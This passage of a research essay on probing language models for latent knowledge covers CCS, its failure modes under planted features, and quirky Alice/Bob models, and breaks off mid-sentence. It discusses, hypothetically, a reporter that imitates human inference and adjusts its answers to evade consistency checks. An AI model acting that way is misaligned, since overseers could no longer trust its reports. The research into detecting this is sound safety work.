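confidence = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

The confidence term is zero because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so either p(x+) or p(x−) is always 0. Neither term can be negative, so a total loss of zero is optimal. The probe's final answer is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which is ½[h(q) + h(q)] = h(q). A real probe can only approach zero loss, because σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of only 0.0001.

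The second theorem covers imperfect probes, the only kind that training produces. Given any probe p and any yes-or-no rule g, we can construct a new probe that keeps p's two scores wherever p's answer agrees with g and replaces each score s with 1 − s wherever it disagrees. Except for ties, the new probe answers every question according to g, and it has exactly the same loss as p.

The consistency term survives because it squares p(x+) + p(x−) − 1, and the replacement only changes the sign of that number. The confidence term needs a small repair. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 have a confidence term of 0.81, but flipping them to 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.01, since the original loss rewards scores near 0 and ignores scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for that lopsidedness and used a symmetric version instead:

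confidence = min(p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−))²

Flipping both scores now just reorders the four numbers, so the minimum stays the same.

In the table, the second theorem amounts to changing one cell. If the model's credence in the polygraph is changed from 0.06 to 0.94 and the other four rows stay the same, the loss on that row remains 0.0036. The probe then gives the beliefs of someone who agrees with the model about everything in the table except the polygraph.

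Levinstein and Herrmann found in practice that a probe can reach low loss without tracking truth. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta, using plain sentences about science and companies paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These sentences resemble the examples Burns and colleagues used to explain CCS more closely than the long film reviews in their experiments do. About half of the sentences of each kind were true.

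| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probe scored nearly every affirmative sentence as true and nearly every negated one as false. It had learned the rule h = 1 for every question, in the notation of the first theorem. At layer 52, it learned something different but no more accurate.

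Normalization is meant to prevent this, but it only removes the difference between the averages of the two halves. These probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can pick up other traces of the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann tried several other designs with similar results, and they agree that a more sophisticated normalization would probably do better. Their result is a good reason not to treat a low loss as evidence of truth. It doesn't show whether CCS finds human beliefs, since a probe for those would have scored far above chance on such easy facts.

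### What a linear probe can express

Farquhar and colleagues state that their theorems prove only that these probes exist. A given probe might not be linear, and training might never find it.

A linear probe can fairly easily match a human's answers to the training questions. Burns and colleagues usually trained on about 600 pairs, or 1,200 activations, and each activation in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers. Because the probe has more weights to adjust than points to fit, it can, barring coincidences, match almost any set of yes-or-no answers to those 600 questions. (It can't answer yes to all of them, because normalization centres each half of the pairs on zero.) But a probe that has only memorized arbitrary answers will be guessing on new questions. To work on those, it has to read something that the model computes for every question.

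The probe in the first theorem needs a quantity that equals h after "Yes" and 1 − h after "No". This is the exclusive or (XOR) of "h is 1" and "the text ends in No", which is 1 when exactly one of the two holds. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from its two inputs. If we plot the four cases as the corners of a square, the 1s sit at diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the 0s. So the language model must already have computed the XOR and represented it along its own direction.

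Beliefs differ from arbitrary features because a model that tracks whether some person would accept the text so far has already combined that person's answer with the word at the end. It is hard to see why a model would combine the length of a question with that word. The first theorem therefore makes CCS look worse than it is on coin tosses and word counts, which a linear probe may be unable to read, but this reassurance does not extend to other people's beliefs.

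Normalizing more aggressively would not help. According to one reply in the comments under *Discussion*, the feature CCS is supposed to find on film reviews is itself an XOR of the review's sentiment and the answer attached to it. Any procedure that removed all such XORs would also remove the truth of the answer.

Models seem to represent a surprising number of XORs. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, another forum discussion, describes experiments in which linear probes could read many of them, including some with no obvious use. One suggestion is that they are accidental, because a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present and a probe can detect the difference. Another is that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them. Sam Marks and Rohin Shah, who debate the question there, both expect the useless ones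 to be weakly represented. Marks thought researchers might be able to cope with features like "true according to Alice", where Alice is a character in the text, but not with arbitrary combinations of everything the model represents. Shah replied that "true according to Alice" is not a strange feature at all, since it is useful for a language model to track.

### Adding more logic

Perhaps negation is simply too weak a test. Probability theory imposes many other constraints, including these:

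p(A and B) ≤ p(A)

p(A) ≤ p(B) whenever A entails B

p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

Kaarel Hänni, writing for a six-person research team, proposed searching for features that satisfy much more of logic than CCS requires. One version would check rules of inference. For example, "A", "if A then B" and "not B" can't all be true, so a search could penalize a probe that scores all three highly. A stronger version would require full probabilistic coherence, meaning that a single probability distribution over possible worlds yields all of the probe's scores. The team had not yet run these experiments. Hänni worried that everyday language blurs the difference between "if A then B", "A and B" and "B, supposing A", and suggested starting with carefully chosen sentences, such as combinations of claims about the heights of famous buildings.

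The human in the table can satisfy all these constraints, and so can the model. The human assigns 0.95 to the polygraph claim and 0.93 to the comet claim. If the human treats the claims as independent, "both" gets about 0.88 and "at least one" gets 0.95 + 0.93 − 0.88 = 1.00. On the same assumption, the model's scores of 0.06 and 0.98 give about 0.06 for "both" and about 0.98 for "at least one". Coherence requires only that some probability distribution fit the scores, whether it represents the human's beliefs or the model's.

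Many different sets of beliefs are logically consistent. Statements are independent if logic allows every combination of truth values among them. However we assign true or false to each one, truth tables fix the value of every compound built from them with "not", "and", "or" and "if", so the assignment breaks no rule of logic. With two choices for each statement, n independent statements have 2ⁿ consistent assignments. The five statements in the table have 32, of which the model holds one and the human holds another. For 600 independent statements, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Every weighted average of these assignments is also a coherent set of credences.

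Entailments between claims reduce the number of consistent truth assignments, sometimes by a lot. For example, there are 16 ways to assign true or false to the claims that the Eiffel Tower is taller than 100, 200, 300 and 400 metres, but only 5 are consistent, because each claim entails the ones before it. Even so, someone who thinks the tower is 250 metres tall is just as consistent as someone who knows that it is about 330.

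Mathematics is an exception. A person who is sure that 91 is prime has made a logical mistake, because 7 × 13 = 91, and a strict enough consistency test would expose it. When logic settles a question, only one answer is fully coherent. But checking for coherence then amounts to finding the proof, and anyone who can do that doesn't need a probe. The exception doesn't cover questions such as whether a camera is showing the real diamond, which logic alone can't settle.

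Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that coherence cannot isolate truth, even under all the axioms of probability. Let P be some property of sentences, such as being commonly believed. For any probability function,

Pr(x is true and P(x)) + Pr(x is false or not P(x)) = 1

because the second possibility is just the denial of the first. So a probe could track "true and commonly believed" instead of truth, and its scores would still add up to 1.

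The identity is correct, but it doesn't quite describe a contrast pair, whose other half is the denial of x. A probe for "true and commonly believed" applies the same criterion to both halves. It gives 0 to "The polygraph works," which is commonly believed but false, and to "The polygraph doesn't work," which is true but not commonly believed. The consistency term for this pair is 1, so the probe fails. A probe for "true or commonly believed" gives both halves 1 and also fails.

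Levinstein and Herrmann's other example, "believed by most people", passes with scores of 1 and 0, though it would fail on questions where most people have no opinion. So even the simple negation test can detect a mixture of truth and popular belief if the training questions include some common misconceptions. It can't detect popular belief alone, which is the case that matters for the human-belief direction.

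### Incoherent people

The argument so far assumes that the simulated human is perfectly coherent, but real people are not. In a well-known experiment, many participants judged it more probable that a woman named Linda was a bank teller and a feminist (A and B) than that she was a bank teller (A). A probe that accurately read a model's representation of their credences would give p(A and B) greater than p(A), and a consistency test that included conjunctions would penalize it. If the model's own beliefs were more coherent than the human beliefs it represents, strict enough tests might distinguish the two.

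This is the best reply to the argument, and it has a real chance of working against the average person's beliefs. But the model's credences are probably incoherent too, for the reasons in *Discussion*, so a probe on the model-belief direction would also fail some strict tests. The reply works only if a probe on the average person's beliefs would fail more, and nobody has established that.

The reply also assumes that the other believer is an ordinary person answering without much thought. People make fewer mistakes like the one about Linda when they have time, training and someone to check their work, and much of the text that models learn from comes from people in that position. A model might, for instance, represent what a careful encyclopedia editor would accept. The editor's beliefs could be nearly as coherent as anyone's and still be wrong wherever the published record is wrong. Farquhar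 and colleagues expect stricter tests to rule out only the silliest alternatives to truth.

### The "look consistent" game

Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar idea for the SmartVault, which was to compare a reporter's answers across many situations. A human simulator handles each situation separately, so its answers might not fit together. It might report tampering in one case but not in an almost identical one, just because the tampering was visible only in the first.

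In their example, some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which looks harmless but can corrupt the camera. Given such a plan, the predictor assigns a 49 per cent probability to tampering, while a human assigns 1 per cent. Both assign a 1 per cent probability to the vault actually stopping the thief. The predictor's probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50 per cent, and the human's is about 2 per cent.

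When the diamond looks safe, the human thinks tampering and a successful defence are about equally likely explanations. Over many runs, a human simulator would therefore report tampering 25 per cent of the time, a safe diamond 25 per cent of the time, and almost never both together. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49 per cent of the time, a safe diamond 1 per cent, and both together 0.5 per cent, as expected of independent events. A strong negative correlation is therefore a sign that the reporter is imitating human inference.

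The human simulator's answers here are implausible, but they are consistent with the laws of probability because a valid distribution has exactly these numbers. The check therefore relies on people's sense of which patterns are likely in the world, as well as on logic.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that makes its answers look consistent. It starts with the human simulator's answers and searches for correlations that would reveal their source. It then adjusts the answers to cancel those correlations without changing what the answers imply about the video, and repeats this until the consistency checks impose little penalty. This defeats the proposal only if such a strategy exists and takes less computation than honest translation.

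There is probably always a story that is consistent but false. Otherwise, consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people also rely on other assumptions to choose between consistent stories, such as that simple models that worked in the past will keep working.

Their argument that it would take little computation is more complicated. Most of the computation depends on the human's model of the world, which could be tiny compared with the predictor's. The reporter also needs to identify the direction of the human's errors, and using the predictor to do this could take a lot of computation. But a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human's network has N variables and the predictor's has 10¹² × N, a network with 2N could reveal many of the human's errors with negligible computation.

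Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They think it is quite possible that some consistency check would make honest translation much easier than cheating.

The counterexample is weaker still against a linear probe on a model whose weights stay fixed. Training a reporter against consistency checks pushes it to learn to pass them. A linear probe can't repair inconsistencies in a human's beliefs, and the model it reads was never trained to pass the checks. The model would have to represent a coherent but mistaken believer for some other reason, such as predicting the writing of careful people who share a mistake. Training the model itself to satisfy the probe would remove this protection, because it would push the activations that the probe reads toward looking consistent.

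## Which of several consistent features a search finds

If a model's activations contain both a model-belief direction and a human-belief direction, either one can achieve a low CCS loss. CCS returns one or the other depending on their salience, or how strongly each stands out in the activations.

Suppose the model's own belief moves the normalized activation 1 unit along one direction, up for a statement the model accepts and down for one it rejects. The model's estimate of what people believe moves the activation 3 units along a perpendicular direction. With weights of length 1, a probe on the human-belief direction scores a pair at σ(3) = 0.95 and σ(−3) = 0.05, for a loss of 0.002. A probe on the model-belief direction scores the pair at 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.07. Both probes are perfectly consistent. Longer weights would bring both losses close to zero, but training adjusts the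 weights in small steps, and at the start the loss falls three times as fast along the human-belief direction.

This matters even if the two beliefs agree on every training question. In that case, the lowest loss for a given length of the weight vector comes from mixing them, one part model belief to three parts human belief. On a new statement that people accept and the model rejects, the human belief contributes 3 × 3 = 9 and the model's contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, so the probe's output matches the human belief. If the model's belief were more salient, the output would match that instead.

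A researcher can unintentionally change which feature is most salient. For instance, some versions of normalization also divide each number in the activation by its standard deviation, which rescales the features. The wording of the prompt, the layer and the token also affect salience.

Supervised probes are less likely to find the wrong feature, because labels can pick out even a faint one. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compares supervised and unsupervised probes at every layer of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The performance of the unsupervised probes changed abruptly between layers, while the performance of the supervised probes did not. According to the paper, this is because a supervised probe works as long as the feature exists, but an unsupervised probe works only if the feature is the most salient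 difference within the contrast pairs.

### Distractions that nobody planted

Schouten and Bloem found a distracting feature in COPA, a test of common sense that gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and asks which is more likely. One item describes a man cutting into a long queue, and the options are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". CCS did little better than guessing on COPA, so they looked at the examples furthest out along the most contrast-consistent direction, and found unpleasant events at one end and pleasant ones at the other. The second most consistent direction picked the right answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. The model had represented the right answer, but the difference in mood was more salient.

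They also compared activations from the answer token with activations from the full stop after it. At the full stop, PCA on the differences failed on three data sets where CCS succeeded.

| Data set | CCS (median) | PCA, first direction | PCA, best of the next four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% |
| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% | 97% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% |

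PCA had found truth in each case but ranked it second or fourth. Schouten and Bloem think the first direction was probably one the activations vary along a lot in general. The consistency term did help CCS here, because it ruled out a feature that was salient but not consistent. It can't rule out someone else's belief, because that is consistent too.

The starting point matters when no feature clearly dominates. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the first may or may not imply the second, CCS's accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49 to 90 per cent, depending only on its random starting weights.

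### Bananas and sheds

Farquhar and colleagues planted distracting features in the prompts. In each experiment they trained one set of probes on a standard prompt and another on a modified prompt, then compared what the two sets had learned. Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They also used T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had studied, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts points into clusters, and ran each from 50 random starting points. They used a supervised probe to show how much information was there to find.

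The first experiment used film reviews. In the standard version, each text ended in "positive" or "negative" as the answer to a question about the review's sentiment. The modified version added a random word after the answer, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word.

On the standard text, all three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50 per cent. PCA and k-means instead sorted the reviews by whether the added word was "banana" or "shed". CCS did the same from many, but not all, of its starting points, often with 100 per cent accuracy.

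This was an extreme distraction because the activations came from the last token, which in the modified text belonged to the random word. The effect was also weaker when Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a passage. The correct choice remained more prominent than the random word, and PCA and k-means mostly found it. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant in general, although some CCS runs on it still found the random words. On T5-11B, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance at identifying topics, with or without the random words, while the supervised probe could do the task.

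### How a consistent probe can detect a banana

Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that only detects "Banana" gives them the same score. If that score is 1, the consistency term is also 1, its worst possible value, which makes the banana result look impossible at first.

This happens because the probe reads an XOR. It gives a high score when the text contains exactly one of the words "negative" and "Banana". Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, which represent the answer, the random word, and the XOR of the two.

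| Text ends in | Activation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The positive halves average (1, 0, 0) and the negative halves average (−1, 0, 0), so subtracting these averages removes only the answer. A probe that reads the second number fails the consistency test because that number is the same in both halves of each pair. The third number has opposite signs in the two halves, so a probe that reads it passes and, with large enough weights, scores a banana pair at nearly 1 and 0 and a shed pair at nearly 0 and 1.

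The final answer, the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), is ½[1 + (1 − 0)] = 1 for every review with "Banana" and ½[0 + (1 − 1)] = 0 for every review with "Shed". The probe reads an XOR, but its final answers show which word was added. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem constructs this probe, with "ends in Banana" as the yes-or-no rule.

The truth of the completed text is also an XOR, so normalization does not remove it either. Two features therefore pass the test equally well, and the search finds the more salient one.

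All this works only if a linear probe can read the XOR. The experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggest that it often can, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) provides evidence against this as a general rule. In two small Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, linear probes could read the individual features perfectly but not their XOR. At all six layers tested, reading the XOR required a quadratic probe, which can multiply activations together. Chinchilla is more than a hundred times larger than either model, so both results could be right.

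*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a case in between. In a tiny artificial network, a linear probe can read the XOR of two inputs, but it needs weights about 2.4 times as large overall as it needs to read one of the inputs, going by the weights the paper gives. Training methods that penalize large weights will therefore tend to find the simpler feature.

That is reassuring for an ordinary supervised probe, but much less so for CCS. In the table, normalization removes the first simple feature and the consistency term rules out the second, so the remaining candidates are both XORs. Farquhar and colleagues also trained CCS without penalizing large weights.

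### Alice's opinions

Real data sets may well contain people's opinions, though they don't have a random fruit at the end of every entry. In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added Alice to the prompt, describing her as an expert at classifying film reviews whose answers everyone agrees with and copies. They followed each review with either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then asked "What do you think?" One half of the pair ended with the answer "I think it is positive", and the other with "I think it is negative".

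All three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. This time CCS did so whatever its starting point. The same happened at the other Chinchilla layers tested. One statement of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL required several, and the main tests on that model used five, with wording like "She is sure you also think it is positive."

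Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion and the word in the answer are the same. That is another XOR, and it is a simpler explanation than a direction for Alice's beliefs because it doesn't require the model to represent anybody's mind. If everyone copies Alice, as in the prompt, an answer that matches hers is also the more likely continuation, so the probe could instead be tracking what text the model predicts.

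The third experiment made word matching harder. The task was to choose which of two topics a passage was about, and half of the passages were about companies. In the modified prompt, Alice worked through three examples. She answered correctly when the passage was about an album but incorrectly when it was about a company, because she was an anti-capitalist who wanted to avoid the word "company". The fourth passage was the real question. The text ended with Alice choosing option 1 or 2, and her opinion of that passage was never stated.

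The researchers used only the passages on other topics to decide which end of the probe meant "true". Otherwise, the usual scoring rule might have flipped a probe that was wrong about companies and made it look right. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and did relatively well on everything else. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations and found separate clusters for the topic and for Alice's opinion, which suggests that PCA could also have given Alice's answers.

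The CCS probes in this experiment differed only in their random starting weights. A researcher who trained only one would have had a roughly even chance of getting Alice's version of the answers, and could not have noticed without labels.

The other two models did not show the effect. T5-FLAN-XXL gave accurate probes with either prompt, and the T5-11B probes had mostly learned whether a passage was about a company. The prompt's wording also makes the result harder to interpret, because the completed text says which option Alice chose. If Alice always avoids "company", a sentence in which she picks the wrong topic is a correct report of what she said. A probe that scores this sentence as true may be detecting the truth of that report rather than of the claim the researchers had in mind.

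So neither Alice experiment shows that CCS can find a direction for another person's beliefs. The same team also looked for cases where CCS finds politically motivated false beliefs, which would have been better evidence, but got no clear result.

### The literal-minded professor

The fourth experiment planted no distracting feature. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, each with a true or false answer attached, and asked whether the answer was correct. They tried three prompts. The first had only the question and answer. The second began by introducing a Professor Smith, whose instructions were to read every question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The third kept the instructions but left out the professor.

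Accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with either of the others, especially for PCA and k-means. The improvement therefore did not require the professor. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such instructions, and that researchers have no principled way to choose among the prompts. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the T5 models.

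With the plain prompt, neither truth nor popular belief seems to have dominated, even though TruthfulQA focuses on misconceptions. The results don't fit well with the probes having found the human-belief direction. A probe that accepted every misconception would be wrong nearly every time, so the scoring rule would flip it and record it as right nearly every time. True and false answers would also form two clear clusters in the activations, with the labels swapped, but the researchers saw no such clusters with the plain prompt.

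The improvement is also ambiguous. The instructions may have made the model's own assessment more salient, or they may equally have made salient what a careful researcher would say. The second explanation is possible even for the version with no professor, because that prompt still described how such a person would proceed.

Finally, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the choice of method mattered. Two independent methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of questions. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would in every case they checked, including cases where both were inaccurate. The two methods often seem to find the same salient feature, which gives some reason to expect future methods to make similar mistakes.

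### Endorsed answers and political claims

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran more realistic versions of these tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which has no chat training. Besides CCS and PCA, they tested prompting methods, combinations of many probes, and easy-to-hard probes, which they trained on labelled comparisons of numbers and then applied to the harder task.

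One test used mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge whether the first solution was better. The researchers added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. In other versions, they added extra punctuation to one solution or put it in the past or future tense.

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
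|---|---|
| Professor's endorsement | fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | changed by less than 5 points |
| Different tense | changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three. That is plausible but somewhat circular, since they infer each feature's salience from the damage it did. Measuring how far each feature moves the activations, before running any search, would be a better test.

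The fall in accuracy could also come partly from a change in the model's own credence, which a perfect probe on the model-belief direction would correctly detect. The endorsements were random, but the model had no information showing this, and a reader who is unsure of the arithmetic has good reason to move towards a professor's answer. This is less of a worry for Alice and the film reviews, because a large model can determine whether a review is positive without relying on her opinion.

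The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements labeled for both factual correctness and left or right leaning, which are uncorrelated in the data. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. The same happened when the prompt asked about factual correctness, except with the combinations of PCA probes. Even the easy-to-hard probes, which used labels on easy questions, made this mistake.

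A similar test used comments from news sites, with toxicity and sexual explicitness as the competing features. All but one of the methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. Cluster-norm, a proposed fix, sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. It made no appreciable difference on the mathematics problems with the professor's endorsement.

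The political result partly reflects what the model had learned. Wording alone often reveals a statement's political leaning, whereas judging whether a claim was accurate may require facts that a model of this size never learned. If so, political leaning was a strong feature for the probes to find, and accuracy was a very weak one. A larger model might do better, but it might also have a more precise representation of what each side believes.

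### From a stated opinion to a common misconception

The experiments so far show fairly convincingly that unsupervised searches favor salient features. They provide much less evidence on whether the human-belief direction is salient in ordinary text. Alice's opinion and the professor's answer are written in the prompt, close to where the researchers read the activations. To use the human-belief direction, a model would have to infer what people think about a topic such as the polygraph when the text mentions no one's opinion. Tracking Alice can help a model predict the next word once she appears, but it is less clear that a model tracks the typical person when the text mentions no such person.

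Planted opinions also disagree with the truth half the time, while a typical human's beliefs disagree with a capable model's on only a small share of checkable questions. A search trained on checkable questions would probably find a mixture of the two sets of beliefs, as in the example with 1 and 3 units. The planted opinions don't show the proportions of that mixture.

Political leaning is a closer analogy in one respect, because the model infers it from the statement without anyone pointing it out. A statement's leaning also predicts which people would accept it. But political leaning isn't a belief, and a probe that detects it could be responding to vocabulary.

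Sturgeon and colleagues' study of historical figures comes closer to the question. Besides measuring the angle between the endorsement direction and the truth direction, they tested how well each could be read in Llama 3.3. A linear probe distinguished falsehoods that a figure would have accepted from those the figure would have rejected with 95.2 per cent accuracy. Their truth probe scored the accepted falsehoods no higher than the rejected ones (averages of −1.10 and −0.97), compared with an average of +0.41 for statements that were true and accepted at the time.

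This suggests that a model can represent the errors of an era separately from truth. Some of the 95.2 per cent may arise because the probe can partly distinguish accepted falsehoods from rejected ones by the kind of claim they make. The instructions for generating the accepted falsehoods specified superseded theories and outdated medical beliefs, while those for the rejected ones specified fabricated historical events, among other things. The accepted falsehoods are also old beliefs, on subjects such as the luminiferous aether that few people today have an opinion about, so the study doesn't test how the model represents the beliefs of a typical living person.

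The right angle between the two directions is also easy to overinterpret. The endorsement direction only separates one kind of falsehood from another. A human-belief direction must also account for truths, because people accept most of the truths they know about.

| Statement | True? | Would people accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar fact | yes | yes |
| A popular misconception | no | yes |
| A falsehood nobody believes | no | no |

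A probe could separate the first two rows from the third by adding some of the truth direction to some of the endorsement direction. The resulting human-belief direction would differ from the truth direction but could still be far from perpendicular to it. The two would give the same answers on familiar facts and obvious falsehoods, and different answers only on the middle row.

Sturgeon and colleagues used labels to find both directions, so their results don't show which one an unsupervised search would find. A direct test would run CCS on a neutral prompt, use familiar facts to decide which end of the probe means "true", and then apply the probe to misconceptions that the model's own answers contradict. Psychological myths would suit this test, since *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* found that language models accept them less often than people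 do. If the probe classified those myths as true, salience would have led CCS to a feature closer to human belief than to the model's own.

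## Whether a model has beliefs apart from those it simulates

A test on psychological myths rests on the assumption that the model has its own view of the polygraph, separate from its estimate of what people think. This is not obviously true of a system that learned by predicting text people wrote. At least three accounts of what such a system holds lead to different expectations about what a probe will find.

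On the *simulation-only view*, there is no model-belief direction. Training rewards a text predictor for guessing what a writer will put next, whether or not the writer is right, so the model learns what both a chemist and an astrologer would write. A truth probe would then detect the beliefs of whoever seems to be writing. For claims about the polygraph, its output should match psychologists' beliefs in a passage that looks like a textbook and the public's beliefs in one that looks like a chat show. If the text gives no clue to its writer, the probe should detect a blend of the likely writers' beliefs.

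On the *central-truth view*, the model keeps one estimate of how things are and adjusts it to suit the speaker. Any two speakers agree about nearly everything, so it takes less room to store the shared facts once and the exceptions separately. The facts also help predict text, even when a character is wrong about them. If a character reaches for a wallet that a thief has already taken, the next sentence depends on the pocket being empty. If this view is right, a probe trained on one speaker should also work for others, at least in layers before the adjustment. But the central estimate need not be the model's own in any interesting sense. It could be the outlook of a typical well-read person, in which case the central direction would be the human-belief direction.

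On the *side-by-side view*, the model has its own beliefs and many simulated ones, each with its own feature, and a probe can read all of them in any context. An astrologer's opinion would be in the activations even while the model is writing as a chemist. This is the hardest case for an unsupervised search because every feature is a candidate on every question.

Collin Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing further. This is a version of the central-truth view with a human at the centre. If he was right, the success of CCS on those models is little evidence about whether it would find the human simulator or the direct translator in a model that had both, since these models had only one truth-like feature to find. Burns concluded, more hopefully, that because nothing in CCS ties it to human opinion, it has a chance of finding later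 models' own beliefs instead if they represent them in the same format. That hope is reasonable, but no experiment on a model with a single truth-like feature could make this outcome more likely.

### Alice and Bob

Researchers can train a model to have two competing sets of answers and then study it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions. The training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice and a particular wrong one when it contained Bob. They repeated this for 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

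Bob's mistakes follow rules. He adds one to the first digit of a sum, so he accepts 25 + 31 = 66. He takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, and he thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive. Unlike the Alice whose opinion Farquhar and colleagues wrote into their prompts, Bob never states a view, so the model has to work out his answer from his name and the question.

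Mallen and colleagues then trained probes in one setting and tested them in another. In their main experiment, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each set and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This tests whether probes generalize from easy questions to hard ones in the case that matters most, where the model's output on the hard questions is wrong.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe fitted to Bob's own labels scored 0.53 on his hard questions, which serves as a floor. A probe fitted to correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's, which serves as a ceiling. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, so it recovered about

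(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.76

of the gap. (The published figure is 75 per cent, which reflects rounding.) When the test involved only the change of speaker and no change of difficulty, the same method recovered 89 per cent.

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 75% | not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
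| PCA on differences | 54% | 36% |

These results fit poorly with the simulation-only view, which predicts that a probe trained with Alice will switch to Bob's answers when Bob is the speaker. In the middle layers, probes mostly kept giving the correct answers. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output instead, as the central-truth view would suggest. But when Mallen and colleagues reversed the experiment, probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts did not follow the model's output in Alice's contexts either. Bob's rule apparently remains readable while Alice is answering, as the side-by-side view predicts.

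### Why CCS fell from 54 to 15 per cent

On Alice's easy questions, the truth, Alice's belief and the model's output all agree, so CCS cannot pick the wrong one. But this depends on someone having already selected questions that the model is known to answer truthfully.

Training on all the questions removes that help. The truth, what Bob would say, and what the person named in the prompt would say are now three different features, and all of them pass the consistency test. CCS recovered only 15 per cent of the gap here, an AUROC of about 0.58, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to decide which end of the probe meant "true". A probe fitted to correct labels in Bob's contexts scored 0.862, against 0.867 in Alice's, so the knowledge was there and CCS failed to find it.

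Unsupervised methods are meant for mixed, unlabelled data, but Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. They valued these methods instead because, when trained on Alice's easy questions, the methods rarely switched to following the model's output.

The average does not show what CCS found instead, because a probe that had learned the named speaker's answer would score near the floor, and so would one that had learned very little. The fall also varied by task. CCS dropped from 93 to 28 per cent on film and product sentiment but stayed at 68 or 69 on squaring numbers. For Mistral 7B, ending the prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct raised the all-questions figure from 23 to 39 per cent for CCS and from 35 to 67 for PCA. Salience seems to explain this too, with the question making the truth stand out more.

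It is unclear how far these results carry over to ordinary models. Extra training introduced Bob, and no earlier text contains anyone who believes that 25 + 31 = 66. His name marks every one of his errors, and he is the only extra person each model has to keep track of. Common misconceptions, by contrast, appear throughout a model's training text. Mallen and colleagues doubt that their finding extends to everyone a model can imitate, and they think it implausible that a base model represents Jennifer Aniston's knowledge in most contexts.

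A more basic limit is that any competent person with an atlas and a pencil can answer questions about capitals and sums as accurately as Alice. A probe that keeps matching Alice's answers could therefore still be reading the human-belief direction. The first CCS experiments had the same limit.

### Characters who are mistaken

Psychologists use stories about a character who misses an event to test whether children understand other minds. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave such stories to Mistral 7B. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking, so she still thinks the pitcher contains oat milk. They trained linear probes to read either the facts of the story or Noor's belief from each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to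 another.

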